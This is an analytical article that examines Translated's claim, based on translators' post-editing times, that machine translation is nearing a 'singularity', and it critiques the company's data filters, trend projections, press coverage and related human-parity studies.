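# Marco Trombetti's claim that translators' editing times show AI nearing human intelligence

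## What Trombetti claimed and how the press reported it

In 2022 Marco Trombetti, the head of the Rome translation company Translated, said that professional translators needed less and less time to correct machine translations. He argued that if the decline continued at the same pace, top professionals would spend no longer checking a machine's translation than a colleague's before 2030. Translated called that point a "singularity", a word usually used for the moment when machine intelligence surpasses human intelligence, and presented its data as the first measurement of how fast AI as a whole was approaching it. By February 2023 popular websites were telling readers that the singularity was seven years away.

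### The company and its stopwatch

Trombetti is a computer scientist. In *The approaching singularity*, an interview with the trade magazine MultiLingual, he recalled founding Translated in 1999 with his wife, the linguist Isabelle Andrieu, as one of the first translation services to work purely over the internet. The company sells both the work of freelance translators and machine translation (MT), the translation of text by software. Each business helps the other, as in the arrangement with Airbnb that Trombetti described on SlatorPod, the podcast of the language-industry news service Slator (2022). For a year, human translators working on Airbnb's texts corrected the suggestions of ModernMT, Translated's own engine, which learned from the corrections. Airbnb then had the engine translate some 700 million reviews and 7 million listings into 62 languages by default, and humans now handle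 about 1% of the content. Trombetti therefore had a commercial interest in good news about MT, which is a reason to examine the numbers closely but not to disbelieve them.

Translators call this kind of correcting post-editing. The translator sees the original sentence next to the machine's version and corrects that version where necessary. Translated has worked this way since 2002. It uses Matecat, a web program that grew out of an EU-funded research project with three European research institutions and became open-source software in 2014. Matecat splits a text into segments, usually one sentence each, and stores the machine's suggestion, the translator's final version and the time the translator spent on each segment. If the translator returns to a segment later, Matecat adds the extra time to the total. Translated collects these records from translators, who use the program for free.

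The company uses these records to calculate its Time to Edit (TTE), which is the number of seconds a translator spends checking and correcting a segment, divided by the number of words in its source text. A ten-word sentence that takes 20 seconds has a TTE of two seconds per word. Trombetti told Slator that older automatic scores measure how far a machine's wording differs from a reference translation, and that this is a poor guide to how much trouble the sentence gives a translator. TTE includes the time a translator spends puzzling over a sentence before changing a single character, and the time spent on a sentence that reads awkwardly but needs no change.

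Translated also counts the errors that reviewers mark per thousand words of a translation (EPT). *This Is the Speed at Which We Are Approaching Singularity in AI*, the company's article setting out the claim in full, put raw machine output at about 50 EPT. The figure falls to around 10 after a top translator has gone over the text, and to 5 after a second professional has done so.

### From "very far" to "really close"

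Trombetti presented the graph before he made the forecast. Slator's *Remote June 2022* (2022), the agenda of an online industry conference, lists his talk, "Understand and be understood", for 29 June 2022. He showed the audience seven years of editing times, which fell in an almost straight line from 3.5 seconds per word to two. He told them that the goal was one second, because translators need about that long to approve a perfect translation. But according to Slator's report of the talk, he also cautioned that the industry was training its models with "the computational capacity of the brain of a mouse", on a thousandth of the words a human being takes in, and that "we are still very far from the solution". According to Slator's (2022) summary of the whole conference, he ended by saying that the journey to singularity was real but would be long.

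In September, Trombetti gave the opening keynote at the Association for Machine Translation in the Americas (AMTA) conference in Orlando. Machine Translate's programme, *AMTA 2022*, lists the talk as "Path to singularity". Two visitors from a rival firm, writing for Pangeanic (2022), found it inspiring and described it as an account of how far the industry had come and what it still had to do to remove language barriers. Their summary gave no date for the singularity.

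Translated's article gave the timeframe only as "the next several years". The company's press release of 13 December, *The Speed of Progress Towards Singularity in AI*, narrowed it to "about six years". In the article, Translated had also written that many AI researchers consider solving translation "the closest thing" to producing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans across the full range of cognitive tasks. The release instead described solving translation as "equivalent" to producing AGI. Eight days later, in a further note, Translated (2022) returned to "the closest thing". The company gave no reason for either change, and "equivalent" may have been just a publicist's simplification.

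Trombetti was less definite about the timing. On SlatorPod, in the last episode of 2022, he said translators could double their productivity "in the next five years or so", which would bring them to one second per word. He told MultiLingual that it was hard to make a prediction and that the last stretch might take longer than the graph suggested. *The Great Gap*, a feature by Warner in the same magazine, shows the line crossing one second around 2028. Silvio Gulizia, Translated's head of content, said in the feature that it could be 2027 or 2029.

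The Next Web (TNW), a technology news site, published the most careful version of the claim on 18 January 2023, in *AI translation firm unveils ‘world-first’ timeline to singularity*. Trombetti told TNW that the singularity would come within the decade for texts of average complexity in the top ten languages. He said it had already happened in a few languages and some specific domains, but added, "For some rare languages and domains it may never come." This claim is much narrower than the titles of the company's own publications suggest.

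Trombetti also told TNW in January that the singularity was "really close". Seven months earlier, in June, he had said it was very far off, using the same graph, in which editing time fell from 3.5 seconds per word to two, with a target of one. The two statements don't quite contradict each other, because in June he was talking about language in general, including the soaring demand for Swahili and Amharic, and in January about ten big languages. ChatGPT had also come out in between, and he discussed it enthusiastically on SlatorPod. It is unclear whether ChatGPT changed his mind, but the editing times had given him no new reason to change it.

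### What he meant by "singularity"

In *The Singularity has been postponed*, the economist Quiggin (2026) traces the word "singularity" to conversations between the mathematicians Stanislaw Ulam and John von Neumann. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge and later the technologist Ray Kurzweil popularised it. Vinge's 1993 essay, *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, used it for a runaway growth of machine intelligence "beyond any hope of control". On SlatorPod, Trombetti contrasted Translated's approach with Kurzweil's. He said Kurzweil had worked out how much computing power and data general AI would need, whereas Translated didn't know what was needed and simply watched how fast it was approaching.

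When the host asked him for something narrower, Trombetti said that the singularity in translation arrives when a professional takes less time to edit a machine's translation than to edit another professional's. The company has mostly kept to that definition since, with the minor difference that in Translated's article the two times only have to be equal. Its target of one second per word is the time it takes to approve a translation that needs no correction. But by the company's own count, a text that one top translator has corrected still contains about ten errors per thousand words, which a reviewer has to find and fix. Reviewing a real colleague's work should therefore take somewhat more than a second per word, and a machine could match human translators before the line on the graph reached the target. In this respect, the target is a harder test than the company's definition requires.

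Trombetti then added a second definition, which Translated uses internally to avoid fooling itself. The machine's output must contain fewer than five minor errors per thousand words, the level of a professional translator followed by a reviewer. The machine must also deliver it in under 500 milliseconds, at about a thousandth of the price of human translation. Raw machine output had around 50 errors per thousand words at the time, so meeting the definition would require a tenfold improvement. Trombetti said he included price because Translated could already build a much larger system that would beat humans in some uses, but it would cost ten times as much as human translators and nobody would pay for it. The definition is a sensible test for a product, but a graph of editing times can't show when a machine will pass it, because the graph doesn't measure errors, delivery speed or price.

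Trombetti told MultiLingual that the singularity everyone talks about is the point where machines are more intelligent than humans, and he distinguished his "language singularity" from it. He was less careful on SlatorPod, where he said the purpose of the study was to predict the approach of the singularity "in general, not just in the language". Using editing times to predict this requires the further premise that a machine able to translate like a human must be generally intelligent. The company's press release addressed that premise in one sentence about what many AI researchers believe.

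In a 2026 interview, Pulse 2.0's *Translated*, Trombetti repeated the comparison with a colleague's work and said he expected the company's next model to meet that standard. Later in the interview he defined success differently, as "AI-assisted translation" that nobody can distinguish from the work of top translators on their own. If "assisted" means that a human still corrects the machine's output, this second standard is much easier to meet than the first.

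### Seven years to the end of humanity

The story reached the general public through the magazine *Popular Mechanics*, under the headline "Humanity May Reach Singularity Within Just 7 Years, Trend Shows". Futurism, a technology site, changed the meaning when it retold the story in 2023. It described the singularity as the moment when AI starts upgrading itself so fast that nothing afterwards is the same, then said that a group of Italian AI scientists had found a new way of estimating how far humanity was from "that point". This applied Trombetti's number to Kurzweil's event. The figure of seven years didn't come from Translated, which had said six, or from TNW, which had said five. Somebody probably took "before the end of the decade" and counted from 2023 to 2030.

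PC Gamer's *Machine translation startup predicts humanity's impending obsolescence* went further. It also drew on *Popular Mechanics*, and reported that Translated expected its AI to match human translators within a decade and the technological singularity to follow. Translated was over twenty years old, though the headline called it a startup. The company had written "Machines won't ever replace humans" in the article that PC Gamer was reporting on, and had forecast at least ten times as many requests for professional translation. That forecast may be self-serving, but it contradicts the headline.

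Other sites ran the same countdown. Mindplex's *Researchers claim that artificial intelligence may reach the Singularity* is dated 2 February 2023. Lifeboat Foundation's repost, *Artificial Intelligence May Hit The Singularity Within 7 Years, Researchers Claim*, has the alarming headline, but its text explains TTE fairly. It ties the date to the moment when editing times match, which is what the company was actually predicting.

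Futurism remarked that a translation company would naturally measure AI by translation, that researchers don't agree on what AGI or the singularity is, and that it wasn't convinced TTE justified a date of 2030. PC Gamer ended by questioning whether progress in language models could predict a singularity at all, and whether understanding language is a sign of intelligence. Neither reported how narrow Trombetti's forecast was. He had limited it to ten languages and average complexity, and said it may never happen in some domains.

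The trade press did better. Warner explained that Translated's singularity meant roughly what others call parity with human translators, and reported that it was much further off for Nepali or Swahili. He also asked people who disagreed. Christopher Kurz, head of translation management at the German company ENERCON, pointed out that readable output can still be wrong and that MT systems couldn't yet follow a client's style guide. Konstantin Dranch of the consultancy Custom.MT thought the machines had already caught up, but only in a few major languages. Warner also recalled that in 1954 the researchers behind the first public demonstration of MT expected to perfect it from Russian into English within five years.

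Translated shares the blame for the exaggeration with the websites that took Trombetti at his word. It used "Singularity in AI", not "singularity in translation", in the titles of its article and press release. It also supplied a quotation from Trombetti, which PC Gamer printed: "All of us understand that we are approaching singularity in AI".

### The countdown goes on

The story kept reappearing, with shorter estimates of the time left until the singularity. In August 2025, the blog posts *Is the Singularity Just 5 Years Away* (survival8, 2025) and *Are We Five Years Away from AI Singularity* (openyourmindabretumente, 2025) both put it five years away. The second post also misdated the Orlando talk to December. In March 2026, a news site published OKDiario's *This singularity could arrive in just four years* (2026).

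| Published | Where | Time left | Year implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | Translated, press release | about six years | 2028 |
| January 2023 | TNW | around five years | 2028 |
| 2023 | Futurism, after *Popular Mechanics* | seven years | 2030 |
| August 2025 | survival8 | five years | 2030 |
| March 2026 | OKDiario | four years | 2030 |

From *Popular Mechanics* onwards, press reports gave the same predicted date. The countdown shrank from seven years to five and then four, which looks like accelerating progress, but it shrank only because time passed, and nobody had measured anything new.

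Worse, survival8 and OKDiario presented the 2022 figure of two seconds per word as current. In 2025, survival8 wrote that editing times had fallen to that level "now", and in 2026 OKDiario wrote that they were close to it "today". If translators still needed that long in March 2026, editing times would not have fallen for more than three years, and the forecast both pages repeated would have lost its basis. OKDiario did include some newer facts about the company, and it told readers more bluntly than most of the 2023 coverage that near-human translation is not AGI. In the Pulse 2.0 interview, Trombetti was aiming for 2027 or 2028 across all major language pairs, and he never adopted 2030 as his date.

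## What the editing times of working translators show

Translated has far more data than laboratory studies of post-editing usually do, and the data comes from translators doing paid work. The fall in editing time from 3.5 seconds per word to two is therefore hard to dismiss. The cause of the fall and how long it could continue are less clear, because the company counted only some sentences, and the translators, their tools and their texts may have changed along with the machine translation systems.

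### The records and the filters

The company Translated collected over two billion edits by 136,000 freelancers, whom it describes as the highest-performing worldwide. However, Trombetti told Slator that 10,000 people produced 90% of the data. The texts ranged from literature to technical documents and included speech transcripts, which machines still handled badly.

Translators chose their own translation engine in Matecat. In 2015 and 2016 the suggestions came from Google's statistical system, which based likely translations on how often words and phrases matched in existing translations. Google's neural system followed. ModernMT, which is also neural, arrived in 2018, and almost all the translators soon chose it.

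The company Translated then filtered the records. One filter concerns translation memories, which are collections of past translations that a program suggests when a similar sentence appears. The last column below is an estimate because the company published no figures on how each filter affected the average.

| Filter | Translated's reason | Likely effect on TTE |
|---|---|---|
| Keep only completed jobs of high quality | none | unclear |
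| Keep only sentences without a translation-memory match | none | higher |
| Keep only English, French, German, Spanish, Italian and Portuguese as target languages | plenty of data, and MT works well | lower |
| Drop sentences that the translator did not edit | they hold no information about TTE | higher |
| Drop sentences that took over 10 seconds per word | probably interruptions or unusual complexity | lower |
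| Drop conversions between variants of one language, such as British to American English | not representative | higher |
| Drop jobs for large customers | customised engines do far better than average | higher |

Several of these choices work against the company's own case. ModernMT's *The March Towards AI Singularity and Why It Matters*, a post on the engine's blog, described sentences without a memory match as the hardest use of machine translation, and noted that engines tuned for large clients already did better than the graph showed. But Translated, which started with two billion sentences, did not say how many remained after filtering, and it did not release the data with its article. Outsiders therefore can't redraw the graph with other filters, which is unfortunate because two of the filters matter a good deal.

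### Three curves through two points

TNW printed the clearest pair of figures available, 3.5 seconds in 2015 and two in 2022. On SlatorPod, Trombetti instead began at 4.55 seconds "in 2007", which is before Matecat existed and may be a slip. He also said that translators had doubled their hourly output in the last seven or eight years, which implies about four seconds in 2014 or 2015. Warner, in *Research from Translated projects that MT is nearing human-like levels of performance*, gave around three seconds for 2017 and just over two for December 2022, and wrote that the time was falling by a little more than a tenth of a second a year. At that rate, cutting the last second would take nearly ten years, but the same article forecast about five, so the tenth is probably a mistake for two tenths.

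The starting value moves the forecast by a year or so either way. The choice of curve matters more. Three simple ones pass through TNW's two points:

- On a straight line, TTE falls by 1.5 seconds in seven years, or 0.21 seconds a year. The remaining second takes about 4.7 years, so TTE reaches the target around 2027. (Translated's own forecast of about six years presumably comes from the full series.)
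- If TTE falls by a constant percentage, the rate is 7.7% a year. Going from two seconds to one then takes about 8.7 years, until around 2031.
- If TTE levels off at one second, only the excess over that second shrinks. The excess fell from 2.5 seconds to one in seven years, or about 12% a year. TTE is still near 1.46 seconds in 2028, and it never arrives.

| Year | Straight line | Constant percentage | Levelling off at one second |
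|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 3.50 | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| 2017 | 3.07 | 2.98 | 2.92 |
| 2022 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 2026 | 1.14 | 1.45 | 1.59 |
| 2028 | 0.71 | 1.24 | 1.46 |

Between 2015 and 2022 the three curves are never more than 0.17 seconds apart, and all of them match Warner's "around three seconds" for 2017. A graph can therefore look straight when the trend is curved. Translated has enough data to test which curve fits best, but it published only a chart. The straight line also can't continue indefinitely, because by 2028 it would mean translators were correcting sentences faster than they can approve perfect ones.

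Logrus Global's *The path to signularity is not linear* made a similar objection. Logrus Global competes with Translated, so it too had a commercial interest in the argument. The company argued that each halving of an AI system's error rate takes exponentially more resources than the last, so editing time must fall more and more slowly and may never reach the target. As evidence, it fine-tuned two translation models, a small one with 7.6 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training) and a very large one with 4.7 billion, by its count. On hLEPOR, an automatic comparison with reference translations, the small model scored 0.49 and the large one only 0.60.

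This experiment is weak support because nobody knows how many seconds of editing a gain of 0.11 points in hLEPOR would save. Logrus Global also wrote that many completely different curves would fit Translated's data, and then that the curve was certainly not straight. It is right that many curves would fit, but that makes it less certain that the curve isn't straight.

Translated agreed that further progress takes more and more resources. TNW reported that its researchers had expected progress to slow down near the target, and the straight line surprised them. The company's "initial hypothesis" was that each step takes exponentially more resources, but that the resources available grow exponentially as well. It cited computing power that doubles every two years, a volume of translated words that grows by 6.2% a year, and a 44-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2019. Over seven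 years, that doubling gives about 11 times the computing power, and the efficiency gain raises the effective increase to nearly 500 times. By this account, it took something like a 500-fold increase to save a second and a half per word. That could well be how the line stayed straight up to 2022, but it would stay straight afterwards only if the resources needed and the resources available kept growing at the same rate.

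### The missing sentences

The company Translated excluded sentences that translators left unchanged. Yet its target of one second per word is the time a translator needs for such a sentence, so the graph compares flawed translations with a target based on flawless ones.

An example with invented numbers shows the problem, which is inferred from the list of filters, not taken from the trade press. Suppose a translator needs one second per word to approve a good sentence and three to repair a bad one. At first the engine gets 20 sentences in 100 right, and the average is 2.6 seconds per word. Some years later it gets 70 right, and the average is 1.6. A graph that leaves out the unchanged sentences would show three seconds in both years, and would still show three if the engine got 99 right. It would fall to one only if translators could read and fix a bad sentence as quickly as they approve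 a good one.

The filter therefore tends to hide progress. It also means that an increase in perfect sentences can't by itself explain the fall from 3.5 seconds to two. Either the remaining faults took less time to fix, or translators got faster at fixing them.

Translated says it filters out unedited sentences because they hold no information about TTE. That is an odd reason, since Trombetti had praised TTE for registering the time translators lose on awkward sentences that need no change, and the filter removes those sentences.

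Phrase, which makes a rival translation program, counts untouched segments for this reason. Phrase's *98*, an article about editing times in its own program, gives the example of a job with five segments, three of which need edits that take 6, 8 and 10 seconds. After an improvement, only the last two need editing. The average over edited segments rises from 8 seconds to 9, while the average over all five falls from 4.8 to 3.6. By this second method, machine-translated segments in Phrase's program take 5.8 seconds on average. For a ten-word sentence, that would be about 0.6 seconds per word, well below Translated's threshold for the "singularity". The two companies' figures aren't comparable, since Phrase counts an untouched segment as zero seconds even though somebody may have read it. But they show how much the measured distance to the "singularity" depends on how untouched segments are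 counted.

Dropping sentences that took more than 10 seconds per word, by contrast, makes the average too low. Some of those times surely included coffee breaks, but others must have come from sentences that the machine had mangled or that were hard to translate. If 5% of sentences really took 15 seconds of work per word and the rest averaged two, the true average would be 2.65 seconds. The effect on the trend is probably milder. Bad machine output was more common in 2015, so the cut-off would have removed more real work from the early years and made the decline look less steep. Phrase tested its own cut-off of 30 seconds per segment and found that it made hardly any difference in large datasets.

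Translated listed no cut-off for sentences that translators finished impossibly fast, though such records do occur. Terribile (2023), in *Is post-editing really faster than human translation?*, analysed 90 million words that 879 linguists worked on for another company, TranslateMedia, in 11 language pairs between January 2019 and June 2021. One English-to-Polish post-editing job had a recorded speed of 9,721 words an hour, which Terribile judged invalid because the translator had also changed about a fifth of the text. For that language pair, post-editing took 18% less time than translating from scratch when extreme values were included, but 4% more when they were excluded.

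### Is one second the right target?

Translated's definition of singularity compares the time spent correcting a machine's translation with the time spent correcting a colleague's. Terribile's data also allow a rough version of this comparison, because a second linguist revised every translation at TranslateMedia and the company therefore had speeds for both. The ranges below cover the middle half of all jobs, converted from Terribile's words per hour to seconds per word.

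| Task | Words per hour | Seconds per word |
|---|---|---|
| Post-editing a machine translation | 530–1,440 | 2.5–6.8 |
| Revising a human translation | 1,200–3,870 | 0.9–3.0 |

Revising a colleague's work took less than half as long as correcting machine translation. TranslateMedia chose between human translation and post-editing job by job, so the texts differed and the ratio is only approximate. Still, the target of one second per word is close to the fast end of the range for revision, which suggests, as Translated's error counts did, that the target is stricter than the definition. Translated could settle this by publishing how long the same translators take to revise each other's work.

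Translated's translators were also unusually fast, at two seconds per word, or 1,800 words an hour. Slator's *Human Translation Speed 2023* lists averages of about 700 words an hour for bank documents and for a novel, and 1,500 for news articles. Translated picks its best people for each job, covers six favourable languages and drops the slowest sentences, which could explain the difference without its average being wrong. But that average describes favourable conditions, and other translators may be several years behind it.

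### Better machines or faster translators

Translated considered two causes of faster editing besides the engines, namely changes in Matecat and changes in the translators, and called both negligible.

Translated argued that the tool did not explain the faster editing, because the time to approve a perfect translation had stayed stable. This is good evidence that a better screen layout had not made reading quicker and that translators had not simply started to rush, since either change should have sped up approvals too. But a feature that helps people type or insert corrections would reduce only the time spent on edited sentences, which are the ones on the graph. The argument also shows that Translated has records for the sentences it left out, and could graph them separately.

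The company replied that the number of errors in the translators' finished work had not changed significantly. That rules out carelessness as the reason they got faster, but they may have got better at post-editing. Enrico Antonio Mion, a translator who trains post-editors, told Slator that his productivity peaks after about three months with the same engine, once he can anticipate its errors.

The mix of translators may also have changed. Trombetti (2023) told a committee of the Italian parliament that translators who use AI were replacing those who don't. Translated said in a December 2022 note that translators who had adopted MT from the beginning had tripled or quadrupled their revenues in seven years, so they were probably doing a growing share of the work. Terribile found that post-editors differed widely in speed, with the averages of the middle half spread over some 600 words an hour.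 A shift of work towards the faster ones could therefore lower TTE even if the machine translation stayed the same. Following the same people from 2015 to 2022 would remove this effect, but not the effect of practice.

The company didn't list the mix of texts among the possible causes, although it had criticised automatic scores for ignoring content type, translators' competence and deadlines. All three affect TTE, and the published average doesn't separate their effects from that of the engine's quality.

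Translated had expected editing times to drop suddenly when neural systems replaced statistical ones, and again with later designs, but they fell smoothly. The company says translators chose when to switch, which spread each gain over time. That is plausible, but times would also fall smoothly if much of the gain came from translators slowly learning to post-edit. Plotting the times separately for each engine would help distinguish between these explanations.

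The neural systems were a real advance and probably account for a good part of the 1.5 seconds. But ModernMT wrote that the progress depended heavily on its own design, on daily corrections from expert translators and on Translated's efficient operations, and that public engines could not easily copy it. If so, the graph measures one company's production system and is a doubtful guide to how fast AI in general is improving.

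### No new figure since 2022

If the straight-line trend continues, TTE should be about 1.1 seconds by late 2026. Translated's later statements don't give a figure in seconds to compare with this. In his speech to parliament in November 2023, Trombetti called progress continuous and unstoppable, and said that within the decade almost none of his translators could improve on the machine in the main languages. Translated's *What Changes for Translators When AI Handles the First Draft*, which is recent enough to mention GPT-5, still describes a linear decline lasting over a decade. Translated's *AI Singularity in Translation* is more cautious and reports that "some experts" believe TTE will fall substantially within the next decade.

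The only real update came on 4 December 2025 at ai-PULSE, an AI conference in Paris. According to *Insights from ai-PULSE 2025*, a summary by the host, Scaleway, Trombetti showed that the curve had flattened, the first slowdown since 2010, and that the projected singularity had moved to the early 2030s. Translated's *Translation and the Limits of Today’s AI* (2025) confirmed that "recent improvements are slowing, even as models grow larger and more expensive". Logrus Global was right about the direction of the curve, but may not have been right about the reason.

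Trombetti blamed the design of current language models rather than a shortage of data or computing power. He said that they cut text into fragments, cannot reason and write at the same time, and learn only from what humans have already produced. This explanation serves the interests of Translated, which is developing a model called DVPS to overcome those limits. It also undermines the company's explanation from 2022. If growing resources had kept editing times falling steadily, and resources are not what is missing now, then they no longer produce the same progress. In the 2026 Pulse 2.0 interview, Trombetti still aimed for 2027 or 2028, which makes sense only if he expects a new model to make editing times fall again.

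However, the slowdown may be partly an illusion. If Translated still leaves out unedited sentences, editing times would level off with a very good engine, because the few sentences that still needed work would be the difficult ones. Translated also hasn't published the share of sentences that translators now approve unchanged, which would show whether this is happening.

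## What controlled experiments and blind comparisons show

Unlike Translated's records, controlled experiments can separate the effect of a better engine from the effect of faster translators, because the researchers decide who works on which text with which engine. The experiments confirm that better machine translation saves professionals time, but the saving varies widely between languages and is smallest for the fastest translators, the group Trombetti's forecast concerns. Blind comparisons of quality support the forecast more strongly. In many language pairs, evaluators now rate the best machine translations at least as highly as human ones. Nobody has published the comparison of checking times that Translated's definition of singularity requires.

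### Timing translators in experiments

In *DivEMT* (2022), Sarti, Bisazza and colleagues had 18 professionals translate the same English texts into six languages, with three translators per language. The texts were 112 short extracts from sites such as WikiNews and WikiVoyage, 9,626 words in all. Each translator translated some extracts from scratch, corrected Google Translate's version of others, and for the rest corrected the output of mBART-50, a weaker open-source model. The researchers varied the order so that every extract was handled in all three ways in every language. The translators didn't know that two engines were involved.

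The table converts the median speeds from words per minute to seconds per source word.

| Target language | From scratch | Correcting mBART-50 | Correcting Google Translate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch | 4.4 | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| Turkish | 3.4 | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| Arabic | 4.6 | 3.7 | 2.8 |
| Italian | 6.8 | 3.8 | 3.2 |
| Vietnamese | 5.9 | 5.4 | 4.6 |
| Ukrainian | 7.5 | 6.1 | 4.9 |

The better engine saved more time in all six languages, but the size of the saving varied widely between languages. Google Translate's median speed-up over translating from scratch ranged from 32% in Vietnamese to 119% in Dutch, and mBART-50's from 10% in Arabic to 95% in Italian. With only three people per language, some of these differences probably come from the translators rather than the languages, as Sarti and colleagues acknowledge. They also didn't check the quality of the finished translations, so some translators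 may have been fast because they were careless.

Google's translations date from October 2021, when Translated's own average was approaching two seconds per word. Only the Dutch translators came close to that. The translators were working in an unfamiliar program on a mixture of topics, which would have slowed them down. But their times include the sentences they left unchanged, which Translated drops from its graph. They left about a quarter of Google Translate's sentences unchanged in Dutch and Italian, but only 3% in Ukrainian and Vietnamese. Translated's filter would therefore distort the averages for some languages much more than for others.

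It is less clear that improving an already good engine saves much time. An earlier English-to-Czech experiment by Zouhar and colleagues, discussed in *DivEMT*, found that post-editing was about as fast as translating from scratch and that small quality gains in good engines made little difference to speed.

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024) tested on a larger scale whether translators work faster with better models. Merali recruited 300 professional translators through the freelance sites Freelancer and Fiverr to translate from English into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic. Each translated one text without any software, then five more either unaided or with one of 13 language models. The models differed in training compute, the amount of calculation used to train them. Experienced translators graded the results, and participants earned a bonus for high grades, which gave them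 a reason not to rush.

Access to any of the models cut the average time per text by 31%, from 601 seconds to 414, with no loss of quality. Among the models, each tenfold increase in training compute cut the time by another 12.3%, and grades rose as well. Because translators were randomly assigned to models, this is good evidence that better models make translators faster.

However, translators who were faster than the median on the unaided text gained only 4.9% from each tenfold increase, compared with 21.1% for the slower half. The true gain for the faster translators could be zero, because the 4.9% corresponds to about 21 seconds per text in Merali's regression, with a standard error of 20 seconds.

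These rates allow a rough check on Trombetti's forecast. Merali cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that training compute would grow about 5,000-fold over six years. If each tenfold increase kept saving the same number of seconds, that growth would cut the average translator's time by about 45% and a fast translator's by about 18%. The forecast requires a 50% cut, from two seconds per word to one. Translated says its translators are among the best in the world, so the 18% figure is probably more relevant. The real gains could be larger, because compute isn't the only thing that improves models.

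### From Microsoft's claim to WMT 2025

Blind comparisons measure translation quality rather than editing time. Evaluators rate translations without knowing whether a person or a machine produced them, and the machine reaches human parity if they rate its translations no worse than the human ones.

In 2018, Microsoft researchers announced that their system had matched human translators on Chinese-to-English news. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk repeated the comparison the same year with professional translators as judges. The judges showed no significant preference for the human translations on accuracy when they saw isolated sentences, but preferred them when they saw whole documents. A sentence that looks fine by itself can still be inconsistent with the sentences around it, for instance by giving the same person's job a different name.

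WMT, an annual conference on machine translation, now gives evaluators whole documents, and in 2025 it chose difficult ones. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, collected output from 60 systems and had people evaluate the most promising systems in 16 language pairs. For 15 of those pairs, the evaluators also judged translations from professional agencies. In most pairs, evaluators marked each error and then scored the translation from 0 to 100.

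| Language pair | Human translation | Best system |
|---|---|---|
| Czech to German | 82.8 | 90.7 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| English to Serbian | 88.7 | 94.2 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| English to Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| English to Chinese | 82.1 | 88.4 (Algharb) |
| English to Maasai | 9.6 | 9.8 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| English to Egyptian Arabic | 78.5 | 77.0 (GPT-4.1) |
| English to Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
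| English to Estonian | 83.1 | 78.8 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| English to Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best system overall, matched or beat the human translations in ten language pairs. The human translations alone ranked first in five pairs, the last four in the table and Japanese to Chinese.

Some of the machine victories seem to have come against poor human translations. In Maasai, a language of Kenya and Tanzania, the machine narrowly beat the human translation, but evaluators scored both below ten out of 100. The Russian human translations also got the lowest average score from two automatic judges, which suggests that the agency did poor work. Kocmi and colleagues caution that the agencies' translations don't necessarily go through the checks that a sworn or published translation would.

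The evaluators were fallible too. On texts that all of them scored, their scores had a correlation of only 0.23 for Chinese and 0.28 for Japanese. A researcher who rechecked the Serbian results found that evaluators had missed nonexistent words and marked correct passages as errors. When the researcher re-annotated 40 of the documents, Gemini still did clearly better than the human translator, although the human produced slightly more exceptionally natural Serbian (about 4% of words, against 3.5% for Gemini).

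The systems had the most trouble with automatic transcripts of speech and scored highest on fiction. The fiction scores don't show that machines have mastered literary translation, because the English fiction was an amateur story from a fan site, the organisers hadn't selected it for difficulty, and evaluators who count errors may not notice when a translation loses the author's voice.

WMT also provides little evidence about the languages on Translated's graph, because it had a human translation to compare against in only one of the graph's six target languages, German. Intento, a company that compares translation systems for business customers, had broader commercial coverage in its *State of Translation Automation 2025*, with 46 systems and 11 language pairs. It found that on standard text, neither reviewers nor automatic scores could distinguish the best systems from human translation.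 Lara, the model Translated launched in 2024, was among the 14 systems at or near that level. Quality varied more between systems in Ukrainian and the Asian languages.

### A higher bar in 2026

By 2026, human translation from scratch was losing its place as the standard of quality. WMT (2026) told entrants in its automatic evaluation task that any reference translations would be machine output corrected by people or selected by software. Cohere's *North Small Translate* (2026) describes an older WMT test as mostly "solved" by the top systems, and the 2026 texts as significantly harder.

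*FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) reports early results from an automatic evaluator that ranked the entries in each language pair. Translations that people made by correcting a machine's draft came first or second in every pair, with an average rank of 1.3. Translations that people wrote from scratch had an average rank of 13.3, in the middle of the table and behind many machine translations.

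If human evaluators confirm FACET's ranking, the best machines now translate better than an unaided person, but a person who corrects their output still improves it. Machines would then have matched unaided translators while professionals still had plenty to fix. That confirmation is far from certain, and FACET's developers say that only human judgments can settle how to read the ranking. Automatic scores can mislead, as in WMT's 2025 results, where a system called Shy-hunyuan-MT came first on them in all but one language pair but fell well behind when people judged the translations, perhaps because its makers had trained it on similar scores.

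*Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) also found that machine translations now surpass the human reference on accuracy. But the ranking of systems changed with the method of evaluation, and the study concludes that any single score gives more weight to some qualities of a translation than to others. "Human level" is therefore hard to define, even when the evaluators are careful.

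Everyday requests can be harder for AI translators than benchmarks. Tencent's *Hy-MT3* (2026) analysed 5,000 translations that the company's previous model made of real-world texts. An automatic judge found at least one accuracy problem in 56% of them, and omissions or additions in 21%. The new model cuts the share with mistranslations by 43%, but somebody would still need to correct many texts. Tencent also asked ten professional annotators to score the same 651 translations out of 100. Their scores for a single translation had an average standard deviation of about 16 points, so one reviewer's score for one text is very weak evidence of its quality.

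### Translated's forecast for 2025

When Translated launched Lara, it brought its forecast for the singularity forward from about 2028 to 2025. Translated's *Introducing Lara, a Breakthrough Translation AI System* (2024) announced that the company expected to reach it with a more powerful version of the model, and defined the singularity by reviewing time, as before. In February, Translated (2025) repeated the forecast as "by the end of 2025".

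The evidence for the new date came from two tests, neither of which measured time. Translated's *A Comprehensive Assessment of Lara's Translation Capabilities* describes both. In one, Lara and three rivals translated 300 English sentences from real tourism, finance and technology projects into nine languages. Three professionals judged each translation without knowing which engine had produced it, and the engine got a point if at least two considered the translation suitable for professional use. Lara scored 65%, while Google Translate, DeepL and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored between 54% and 58%.

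This was a sensible way to compare engines, and Lara's lead looks real. But the test included no human translations, so it can't show how close Lara came to a professional translator. Taken literally, the result also means about a third of Lara's sentences weren't good enough for professional use.

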